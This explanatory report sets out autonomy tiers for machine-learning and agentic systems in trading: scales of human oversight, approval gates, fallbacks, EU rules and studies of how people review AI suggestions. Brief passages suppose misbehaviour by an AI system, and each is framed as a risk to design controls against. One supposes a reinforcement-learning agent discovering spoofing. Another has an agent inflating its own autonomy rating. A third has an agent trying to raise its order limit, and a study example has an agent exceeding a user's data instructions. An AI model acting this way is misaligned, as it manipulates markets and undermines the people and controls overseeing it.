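# Autonomy tiers for machine-learning decisions in automated trading

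## What does machine learning decide in automated trading?

Automated trading, also called algorithmic trading, uses a computer program to set at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. For decades, people wrote the rules these programs followed. Machine learning replaces some of those rules with models fit to data, which make some of the choices that traders or programmers used to make. A firm can grade these choices by autonomy tier, meaning who or what must authorize a class of decisions before it takes effect. The six-tier scale used here combines several published scales, and no regulator or standard prescribes it.

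*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides the history of financial automation into three generations: rule-following algorithms, then predictive models, and now "agentic" systems, which carry out a chain of steps, in some cases from reading information to placing a trade. The older kinds are still in use, and a trading system in 2026 usually combines more than one kind. To find out what machine learning decides in such a system, one has to examine it step by step.

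### One trade from data to market

Suppose a fund buys 1,000 shares of a company at about $50 each. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow an illustrative case in *AI in Trading* (2026), a report by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). FMSB is a private body whose members take part in wholesale markets, where institutions trade with one another. Its case concerns a currency liquidity provider, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell currencies.

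The system first takes in market prices, the firm's own holdings and perhaps text. In FMSB's case, language models turn news, central-bank data and analysts' reports into signals about market mood and the economy. These models are slower than the rest of the system, so the firm keeps their output several steps away from any client or trading venue.

The next step is the signal, a forecast that the fund could trade on. For example, a model might predict that the share will rise by 0.4% over two days, which would be a gain of $200 on $50,000 of stock.

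To set the position size, a fund combines the price forecast with the output of other models. One compares the fund's holdings with the risk it is willing to bear, and another estimates how far the purchase will push up the price. If a $50 share is forecast to rise 0.4% and trading costs 0.1%, buying 1,000 shares leaves an expected profit of $150. Buying 10,000 would move the price further, and if that raised the cost to 0.5%, the fund would expect to lose $500. An error in the cost model can therefore make a trade unprofitable even when the price forecast is right.

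The system then turns "1,000 shares" into orders with prices and times. A common method targets the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) by spreading the purchase over the day in proportion to the market's trading volume. If a model forecasts that 12% of the day's volume will trade in the first half hour, the algorithm sends orders for 120 shares in that period. FMSB gives VWAP as its example of a narrow role for machine learning, in which models forecast prices and volumes while ordinary code splits, schedules and sends the orders. In the currency case, a learned model has the wider role of helping to work out how, where and when to trade.

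A smart order router picks the exchange or other venue for each piece of the order. FMSB points out that this choice may not be hard in itself, but the router can make it at great speed and scale.

The last step is the risk checks, which compare the order with limits on price, size and total position. In the case FMSB describes, they sit outside the machine-learned part of the system and do not depend on it. A firm could also use a machine-learned model for these checks. FMSB reports no such use in wholesale markets and warns that it could create new risks for the market as a whole, because the independent checks limit the damage from a mistake made at any earlier step.

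### The kinds of model

Supervised prediction is the oldest and most common approach. Engineers show the model past data and what happened next, and adjust it until its outputs come close to the known outcomes. The trained model outputs a number, such as the 0.4% forecast, which something else must turn into a trade.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions. The program tries an action, receives a score, and over many rounds shifts toward actions that score well. In another of FMSB's illustrative cases, two dealers use reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. Each agent adjusts its own order sizes and the gap between its buying and selling prices, with little human input.

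A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a news search or a brokerage account. It receives a goal in plain words, breaks it into tasks, calls the tools, reads the results and revises its plan. A user can describe a strategy in a sentence instead of programming it. Gong divides such an agent into four layers: data, reasoning, strategy, and execution with its controls. Together, these layers can handle every step of the 1,000-share trade.

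### A decision and the policy behind it

A component is one model or agent inside the trading system, with its own inputs, outputs and permissions. It makes individual decisions, such as "buy 1,000 shares now", according to a policy. The policy is everything that determines how the component acts, including its strategy rules, its objective, its model weights (the numbers set in training) and the instruments it may trade. In reinforcement learning, "policy" has a narrower meaning, the function π that assigns an action *a* = π(*s*) to each situation *s*. The broader meaning is more useful for control because a firm can change how a component trades by altering its objective or its list of instruments as well as its weights.

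The loss from one bad decision is limited to one order, but a bad policy repeats the mistake in thousands of orders, and a person looking at any one of them may see nothing wrong. In FMSB's bond-dealing case, an agent trained to get the best execution might discover that placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly canceling them affects the chance that its real orders go through. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. FMSB raises it as a conceptual possibility and reports no instance. Each of those orders could pass a check on price and size because the offense lies in the pattern of orders.

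Written instructions do not settle the policy either, as public contests among language models showed. The startup Nof1 ran four contests under different conditions, giving eight models $10,000 each per contest to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported that in one contest xAI's Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt. A difference in one run could be chance, but Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also described differences in style: Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones, and Qwen would borrow heavily. The models together lost about a third of their money, which is weak evidence about the stronger models released since. The gap in trading frequency matters more here because it suggests that a firm may change its policy by swapping one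 language model for another, even if the prompt stays the same.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in finance usually describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) defines all three and adds a more cautious level, human support. In its survey, 143 companies that sell AI to the financial sector reported the most advanced level their products allow.

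| Level | Who does what | The 1,000-share order | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | The system recommends and a person decides | A trader reads the forecast and writes the order | 21% |
| Human in the loop | The system acts once a person approves | The system prepares the order and waits for the trader | 29% |
| Human on the loop | The system acts and a person can intervene | The order goes out while a trader watches and can cancel what remains | 26% |
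| Human out of the loop | The system acts with full autonomy | The order goes out with no person overseeing it | 24% |

The vendor shares cover every use of AI in finance, and the Cambridge report's examples of tasks that suit high autonomy are monitoring transactions and sorting alerts. The shares therefore don't measure how many trading systems run unattended.

Phrases such as "human in the loop" describe how a particular action is handled, so several can apply to one component. A trader may approve every order that a model prepares while nobody reviews the weekly retraining that changes which orders it prepares. Anyone who calls a trading system "human in the loop" therefore has to specify which actions a person reviews.

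### Support tools, input modules and system logic

FMSB sorts the uses of AI in wholesale trading by how close the output comes to the market. Support tools, which typically do not interact with the market, take over clerical and analytical work. For example, software can extract the details of a client's request from a chat or phone call and fill in a trade ticket.

Input modules supply information to a larger trading system, as the volume forecast does for the VWAP algorithm. Practitioners cite this use most often, and FMSB regards it as an incremental improvement on long-used statistical methods. In system logic, the model itself makes part of the trading decision. This category includes the smart order router and would also include a bot that carries out a longer sequence of tasks on a person's behalf. FMSB's list includes uses that firms are only exploring, so a listed use may not be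 in live trading.

The boundaries depend more on how a model's output is used than on the model's technique. In a third FMSB case, a model searches a firm's notes and emails about a client who has asked for a price. It finds that the client has been trading less than agreed and recommends a worse price. In some setups, that recommendation goes to a salesperson, who can ignore it. In others, it goes straight into the pricing engine and changes the quote. The model produces the same output in both, but it sets a term of the trade only in the second. This fits FMSB's broader view that risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task rather than the technique, and it is a good reason to grade decisions instead of models.

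### How far this had gone by late 2026

In February 2026 FMSB reported that market-facing AI in wholesale markets does not operate with full autonomy. This means that people supervise the systems and can step in, and that independent limits stand between the models and the market. It cannot mean that a person approves each order, because FMSB also writes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. FMSB based its report on discussions with practitioners at its member firms, who know their own systems but have an interest in describing them as well controlled.

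Later statements point the same way, though they add less evidence than their number suggests. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech given in June, Breeden (2026) cited FMSB's review in saying that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and that keeping a human in the loop for every action of an agent is unlikely to be realistic. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that institutional traders told Risk.net in November that agentic traders were still far away, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders are well placed to judge both, but their own jobs are also at stake.

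Retail trading has moved faster. Individuals could automate their trades long before language models, for instance with programs called Expert Advisors on the MetaTrader platform, but they needed code. In late May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside AI agent to a dedicated account, separate from their main holdings. The agent can place trades without a manual trigger (Quartz, 2026). At launch it could trade only stocks. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the customer is notified of every trade, can disconnect the agent at any time, and is responsible for whatever it buys. In the terms used above, the customer is a human on the loop, provided they follow the notifications. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure that an agent's strategies can be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

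Other brokers offer more limited tools. *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance* (Bonabi, 2026) describes one from ThinkMarkets that executes orders typed in ordinary language and one from eToro that builds a portfolio from a conversation. Bonabi, a regulatory lawyer who now sells compliance software, distinguishes AI that carries out a client's own instruction from AI that recommends investments or makes discretionary choices. The instruction "Buy 1,000 shares" leaves the machine little to decide. "Buy more when the price drops" lets it decide the timing and perhaps the amount, and an instruction to look for promising stocks leaves it nearly everything.

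Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that by the end of September Robinhood was offering new agents to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. That figure counts everyone who may use the agents. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers with agentic accounts seemed to use them mainly for research rather than placing trades.

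### What the 52% figure measures

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 29% were piloting agentic AI and another 23% had gone further. The combined share was 52%, with fintechs (57%) ahead of traditional institutions (45%). Accounts of AI in finance often repeat this statistic as about half of financial firms already using agentic AI. Retail Banker International, for example, reported that 52% were "already experimenting" with it.

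The question covered agentic AI anywhere in the firm. A bank testing an agent that answers customers' emails counts the same as a fund whose agent trades, and the sample includes insurers, payment companies and lenders that may not trade at all. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and the Cambridge researchers caution that those keener on AI may have been more likely to reply. A pilot can also be very small. Of the fintechs that disclosed their annual AI spending, 45% put it below $10,000. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised treating claims of AI adoption skeptically, partly because the industry has no clear definition to measure them against.

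A survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, cited in the Cambridge report, found that 21% of financial institutions had deployed AI agents. That is close to Cambridge's 23% and suggests that the lower figure is more reliable, but Nvidia's figure also covers every kind of work. For trading, the Cambridge survey measured only the use of AI in general. About two in five firms were at least piloting AI in "trading and portfolio intelligence". That category includes older forecasting models as well as agents, and it does not separate systems that place orders from those that only inform a trader.

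## How are tiers of autonomy defined?

Engineers graded automation long before machine learning reached trading desks. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate underwater vehicles remotely and how the operator's job changes as a computer takes over more of it. Their work led to a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. In its best-known form, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full list of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts on its own and reports less at each level. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

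The definitions of levels 5 and 6 differ only slightly, but the practical difference is large. If a program generates an order to buy the 1,000 shares from the earlier example while the trader is away from the desk, the order waits at level 5 but goes to the market at level 6.

A single number is a poor measure of autonomy in a system that does several jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four stages to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own level, from manual to automatic. A fund's software might collect prices and compute forecasts unaided, leave the choice of trade to a person, and then split and send the order automatically. This software is highly automated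 at every stage except choosing the trade, where the fund commits its money.

Researchers also used such levels to predict how human operators would behave, with less success. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, another human-factors researcher, agreed with him that the models may not describe operators in complex systems, and wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. A firm can use a level to record that a trader must approve an order, but it needs other evidence to learn how carefully the trader reviews it.

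### The user's role

Carmakers and regulators later adopted a similar scale for driving automation, SAE J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces current scales for AI agents back through the driving scale to the undersea one. ARC uses the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user.

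Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its tasks at any time. A consultant leaves the planning to the agent but gives it feedback and preferences. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission, and an observer only watches.

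The word "approver" can mislead, because an agent at this level, the second most autonomous of the five, needs approval for only some actions. If the fund's trader were the approver, the agent might buy 1,000 shares without asking and seek permission only for orders above $100,000. An agent that needs approval before carrying out any suggestion belongs at the operator level, the least autonomous. A vendor that advertises "human approval" could mean either arrangement.

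Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system could still count as having an approver if one program approved another's orders. A scale for trading controls has to specify that the approver is a person.

Autonomy can be defined separately from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. In a trading firm, the same contrast exists between a forecasting program that runs overnight without access to the order system and an agent that has a brokerage account but asks before every order.

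### IOSCO's four levels

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published four levels of human involvement in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (May 2026). They are close to the four in the Cambridge survey, with "human in control" in place of "human support". At the "human in control" level, the system cannot act alone, and the person uses or ignores its output at will, according to Mondaq's legal bulletin *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. The software vendor ipushpull labels the human-in-the-loop setting "IOSCO Level 2" in *Where should AI operate in your process?*, a page on its website. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) had used "human in the loop" more loosely, for a person's active part in a system's training, operation or evaluation.

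The vendor ipushpull writes in *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* that AI plays no active role when a human is in control. But the bulletin's definition allows the system to produce recommendations at that level, so a forecasting model whose output a trader reads would belong there. Mondaq lists the levels without numbers and presents human oversight as one of three factors in a supervisor's risk assessment, along with the system's complexity and the harm it could do to clients and markets.

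Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding and non-prescriptive, so firms do not have to adopt its levels. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, also left the details to firms in its October 2026 guidance. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

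### Capability and permission

Some scales tie autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues (2023) expected higher levels of autonomy to come with progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

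Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this distinction into a review procedure. They work at ExxonMobil and wrote the framework to fit the company's own reviews of AI projects. One of their scales grades capability, from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. The other grades allowed autonomy:

- A1: the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
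- A2: it gives recommendations, and people carry them out.
- A3: it carries out tasks of several steps under supervision.
- A4: it pursues a goal that people have set, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- A5: it acts on delegated authority, within policies that people wrote beforehand.

A reviewer first grades the agent's capability, which caps its permission level. An agent at C4, for example, can receive A4 at most. The reviewer then judges whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, the agent gets a lower level, and if it is too high even at A1, the firm has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues compare this to how organizations treat employees, who may be fully able to do a task and still need approval.

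Separating capability from permission is useful when a fund switches to a stronger language model, because the system becomes more capable immediately but its permissions stay the same until someone decides to change them.

The procedure's condition for A3 fits trading less well. It lets an agent act without explicit approval if people can reverse the action or limit the damage. A fund can cancel an order that has not yet traded, but once it has bought 1,000 shares at $50, it can undo the purchase only by selling them. If the price has slipped to $49.80, the fund loses $200 plus the transaction costs of both trades.

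The other difficulty is the capability ceiling. Zheng and colleagues place a plain time-series forecast of a market at C1, which limits it to A1, where it runs only when a person calls it. Yet simple programs have sent orders unattended for decades, and this is tolerable because of the limits placed on them, not their intelligence. Feng and colleagues allow for such programs by accepting that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

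### Fallbacks and moving levels

In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) also ask who takes over when an agent cannot continue. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The draft's five tiers start at T0, where the agent can only read or suggest. At T1 it helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2 it carries out a longer task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without approval inside limits enforced by software, and after a failure it must, as far as possible, put itself into a tested safe state.

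A further status, U for "unprofiled", covers deployments whose limits, fallback or permitted actions nobody has specified. A firm that finds such a deployment has to fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

When a T3 trading agent meets an unfamiliar market, it hands over to a trader. The trader may be slow to respond after hours of watching the agent work correctly. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback. They also assign tiers to deployments rather than products, because the same agent poses different risks in a test environment with read-only access than in live use with working credentials.

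*CoPilot-Finance*, a framework for investment advisers, lets the level of autonomy change from one decision to the next. Its five levels run from passive display of information to conditional full autonomy. An algorithm selects the level based on the complexity of the decision, the adviser's expertise and market risk. In simulations with 48 synthetic adviser profiles, decision quality improved by an estimated 28% and decision time fell by an estimated 35%. Only tests on real advisers, which have not yet been done, can show whether people keep track of a changing level. A trading firm that copied the idea would also have to protect the algorithm's inputs, because an agent that could rate its own decisions as simple could give itself more autonomy.

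### What each scale measures

The published scales use similar numbers for different things, so a "level 3" on one cannot be converted into a "level 3" on another.

| Scale | Levels | What it measures | What changes from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | The person's role | From doing everything to having no say |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A range for each of 4 stages | The person's role, for each kind of work | From manual to automatic |
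| IOSCO, as summarized by Mondaq | 4 | The person's role | From free use of advice to no involvement |
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | The person's role | From operator to observer |
| *CoPilot-Finance* | 5 | The permission granted, decision by decision | From displaying information to conditional full autonomy |
| Hsu and colleagues, autonomy tiers | 5, plus U | The person's role, including the fallback | From suggesting to acting without approval |
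| Hsu and colleagues, action classes | 12 | The kind of action | From reading data to creating other agents |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | 5 | The permission granted | From single tasks on request to delegated authority |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | 5 | The model's capability | From returning a result to running an operation |

### A working scale of six tiers

The scale used here measures what a component is permitted to do. It grades classes of decisions, because one component can make several kinds of decision. It keeps the published scales' distinction between approved and independent action, and their requirement that something outside the agent enforce its limits. It adds tiers for changes to the trading system itself, which scales based on the user's role do not grade separately.

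| Tier | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Advisory | Inform a person, without setting any parameter of an order | A model forecasts a 0.4% rise, and a trader decides whether to buy |
| 1. Approved action | Prepare an order and send it only after a person approves | An agent drafts an order for 1,000 shares and waits for the trader |
| 2. Bounded execution | Send orders by itself within limits enforced outside it | An algorithm buys the shares in pieces, and separate software rejects any piece above 200 shares |
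| 3. Bounded adaptation | Change its own settings within ranges approved in advance | The algorithm raises its share of market volume from 8% to 11%, within an approved range of 5% to 15% |
| 4. Policy change | Propose a change to its policy, which takes effect only after a person approves | The system proposes adding stock options to the instruments it may trade |
| 5. Forbidden | Nothing: the system may never make or apply these changes | An agent tries to raise the 200-share limit, and the software refuses |

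Tiers 1 and 4 both depend on an approval gate, a point where a proposal waits until an authorized person accepts or rejects it. Tier 5 covers changes to the system's own tier, limits, approval rules, logs and kill switch (the function that cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once). People can still change these things through procedures the system cannot access. The published scales described above have no such tier, though Hsu and colleagues have firms list the kinds of action an agent may not take.

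A single algorithm can operate at several tiers on the same day. It might send orders at tier 2, adjust its share of the volume at tier 3 and propose a new instrument at tier 4.

### Why tier 4 allows less than tier 3

A component at tier 3 changes its settings by itself, while a system at tier 4 has to wait for a person. Tier 4 has less freedom despite its higher number because the scale also ranks how far a decision reaches.

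A poor setting, unlike a single mistaken order, keeps costing the fund money until someone corrects it. If it costs $5 an order and the component sends 200 orders a day, the fund loses $1,000 a day, although the approved range keeps the setting from getting much worse. A policy change can take the component outside everything the firm has tested, for example by having it trade options, whose prices behave differently from share prices. A range approved for the old policy may not limit the damage, so a person must be involved again. At tier 5 the system would change the controls that catch its other mistakes. Even if a person approved each proposal, the system would still be applying changes to its own supervision.

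A firm has to list the decisions a component may make and give each class of decision its tier. It should not use a tier number as a ceiling, because permission to operate "up to tier 3" would let a component adjust its own settings but forbid it to suggest a policy change that a person would review anyway.

### Two axes instead of one

A firm could avoid the oddity by grading reach and authorization separately. The tiers then fall into a grid.

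| What the decision changes | A person approves each one | The system acts within fixed limits | The system may never do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | – |
| A setting within an approved range | – | Tier 3 | – |
| The policy | – see below: Tier 4 | – | – |
| The limits, approval rules, kill switch, logs or tier | – | – | Tier 5 |

In the policy row, tier 4 covers only changes that a person approves. No tier covers the neighboring cell, where a system rewrites its policy within fixed limits without a person's approval. Such a system is in breach under the six-tier scale, but the grid includes it as a combination that a firm could choose.

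Tier 0 lies outside the grid because advice changes none of these things. The other five tiers fill five of the twelve cells, and some of the empty cells describe reasonable arrangements. For example, a cautious firm might want a trader to approve every change to a setting, even within the approved range, but no tier on the single scale covers this.

Hsu and colleagues use four axes: the autonomy tier, the agent's setting, the actions it can take and the controls around it. They argue that one axis is too few because agents can do many more kinds of things than cars can. They write that, judged by the action alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Zheng and colleagues, however, point out that lawyers and risk staff also have to apply a scale, and that people apply a complicated one inconsistently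 or ignore it.

Each argument holds for a different task. A grid is better for an inventory of what a firm already runs, since it can record arrangements that nobody would have approved. Six tiers are easier to use for granting permissions, because each tier has its own set of controls and the tiers exclude the most dangerous combinations.

### Five hard cases

A price forecast belongs in tier 2, rather than counting as advice, if it automatically feeds an execution algorithm. When the forecast rises, the algorithm buys sooner, so the forecast helps set the timing of an order without a person reading it. The law draws the line between advice and automated trading at nearly the same point. The tier 2 rule also covers every data feed and news model upstream of an order, but they do not each need a separate limit, because checks on the final order can cover the whole chain. The firm still needs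 to know which models feed the algorithm so that it can test them together.

An order that goes out after 30 seconds unless the trader objects is in tier 2. It resembles tier 1 because the trader can stop it, but, as at level 6 of the undersea scale, it goes out if the trader says nothing. A trader who is away hasn't authorized the order, so it needs outside limits that work when nobody is watching.

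A trader can also approve orders without really reviewing them. One who accepts 400 orders a day after two seconds each spends about 13 minutes on all of them. Hsu and colleagues would classify such a deployment by how it operates in practice, moving it from T2 to T3 if the logs consistently show reflexive acceptance. On the six-tier scale, it no longer qualifies for tier 1, and it qualifies for tier 2 only if limits outside the component are in place. A firm that had relied on the trader to catch errors may have no such limits, and its system then fits no tier, much like a deployment with status U. Speed alone is not enough to reclassify a system, because quick approval of routine orders can be correct.

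An agent that chooses between two strategies fits tier 3 if the firm has approved both strategies and the agent's freedom to switch between them, because the choice then works like a setting with two permitted values. The case is harder to place because strategy rules are part of the policy, which suggests tier 4. Approving each strategy separately is not enough. Suppose that every switch means selling $50,000 of one stock and buying $50,000 of another, at a cost of 0.1% each way. One switch costs $100, and 20 in a month cost $2,000, a loss that a test of either strategy alone would not show. The firm therefore has to test the switching as well, and can limit how often it happens. If the agent writes a third strategy, that is a proposal at tier 4.

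In the last case, one agent retrieves market data, another constructs an order and a third submits it. The agent that retrieves data would look harmless in a review of its own permissions, and the one that submits orders might appear to follow instructions. Hsu and colleagues note that such a group can carry out an action that no member could alone, and they record and test the system as a whole. Together the three agents trade without a person's approval, so their joint decision belongs in tier 2. Adding a fourth agent to approve the orders would not move the decision to tier 1, which requires a person's approval.

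## What does human approval of a trade add?

At tier 0 a person writes every order, and at tier 1 a person accepts or rejects each order that the component writes. According to McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the hedge fund Bridgewater has dashboards that require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade. A sign-off prevents a loss only if the person notices that the order is wrong, and in experiments people often miss errors. European regulators don't accept a sign-off as a substitute for other controls.

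### The legal line between advice and automated trading

The EU law MiFID II regulates algorithmic trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) states in a published answer, *Algorithmic trading* (2017), that an algorithm is outside those rules if it only informs a trader of an opportunity and the execution is not algorithmic.

If a program sets an order's price, timing or quantity, MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a person approves the order. The directive's definition of algorithmic trading mentions "limited or no human intervention", so some firms may argue that a trader's approval puts them outside it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) rejects this argument because an algorithm still determined part of the order. The briefing is non-binding, but ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in inspections and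 when they authorize firms.

If a model forecasts that a stock will rise, and a trader chooses the quantity and price, say 1,000 shares at $50, and sends the order by hand, the trade is outside the rules on algorithmic trading. The rules apply if the trader gives the same order to a VWAP algorithm, because the execution is then algorithmic, or if an agent drafts the order and the trader clicks "approve". The case is harder if the trader retypes the agent's numbers into an order ticket. ESMA's test is whether an algorithm determines any parameter of the order, so retyping probably doesn't take the trade outside the rules, at least if the trader never changes the numbers.

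A firm that relies on approval therefore still needs limits that block excessive orders, tests after every material change, and a yearly self-assessment.

ESMA expects firms outside the rules, even those that trade entirely by hand, to guard against erroneous orders. They could, for example, set a maximum order value or a price collar, which stops orders priced too far from the market. If a trader at tier 0 types 100,000 shares instead of 1,000, one of these controls should stop the order.

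### How far advice moves a decision

An AI adviser can do harm even if it has no access to the market. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was worse however the market performed because of its fees. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The share rose to 87.2% when a chatbot promoted that fund, and fell to 34.4% when the researchers told the same chatbot to promote the worse one. Participants followed the chatbot just as much when they knew it came from a bank with a possible financial interest in their choice.

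Bad advice from the chatbot hurt more (29 points) than good advice helped (24 points). If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the chatbot would have to be right about 55% of the time for people to benefit from listening to it. The 3,700 participants were mostly members of the public, and the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so a professional reading a plain forecast might be harder to sway.

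In an experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees each divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation had no detectable effect.

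The main control at tier 0 is technical. The component's credentials let it read data but not send orders, and no execution algorithm reads its output. The firm should also record each forecast with its time and source data, along with what the trader then did. A desk could copy the Korean design and have traders write down their own view before they see the forecast. It could then measure how much the model influences them and whether their trades improve.

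### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt often shows only the next step, which can look harmless even when the whole sequence is not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains. In trading, ten individually acceptable orders can similarly add up to a position that nobody would have approved.

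Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
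| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, organizing it better, may have had no effect on unsafe approvals, since the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious. A trader who sees one faulty order in several hundred may be less alert.

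For the 1,000-share order, a useful screen would show at least the following.

| Information | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact order | Buy 1,000 shares at no more than $50.15 | The agent's summary differs from the order |
| Current price and movement since the proposal | $50.10, up $0.10 in four minutes | Most of the expected profit is gone |
| Resulting position | 9,000 shares now, 10,000 afterward | Small orders are building a large holding |
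| Reason, with a link to the evidence | Forecast of 0.4%, based on this morning's earnings report | The model misread the news or used an old report |
| Expiry | 10:05, or earlier if the price passes $50.15 | The trader is approving an outdated order |

The price movement matters because the expected profit after costs was only $150. If the price has risen from $50.00 to $50.10 by the time the trader looks, only $50 is left, and at $50.15 the expected profit is gone. An order that was worth placing when the agent proposed it can be worthless a few minutes later, even though every number in it is unchanged.

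The reason given for a trade needs a link to its source, because the Korean result suggests that an explanation alone may not change what people do. With a link to the earnings report, for example, a trader can check the reason instead of just deciding whether to believe it. The approval should also apply only to the exact order the trader approved, so that any later change to the quantity or price sends it back to the trader.

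*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how some agent software offers "edit" as a third choice besides "approve" and "reject". A trader who likes the idea but not the size can cut the order to 500 shares. Correcting an order should take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. For unusually large orders, a firm can make approval take more effort. ESMA recommends that traders who override a warning do something active, such as re-entering the order's details.

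### When nobody answers

An order should lapse if the person asked to approve it doesn't respond. If the system sent it by default, the decision would belong in tier 2. The table of fallbacks in Hsu and colleagues' draft doesn't settle this point. Where a person approves every material action, they name that same person as the fallback, which doesn't help when the person is unavailable.

Before a proposal expires, the firm can send it to a second authorized trader. If neither trader responds in time, the component should prepare a new proposal at the current price, because market conditions may have changed. The firm should also count expired proposals, since a rising number is a sign that the component proposes more trades than staff can review.

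Letting the 1,000-share purchase order lapse forfeits the $150 of expected profit. Letting an order to sell a falling stock lapse could cost much more, because an approval gate does not limit the loss while the order waits.

### How often people catch a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Training does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, all had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors averaged 73.3%.

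Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

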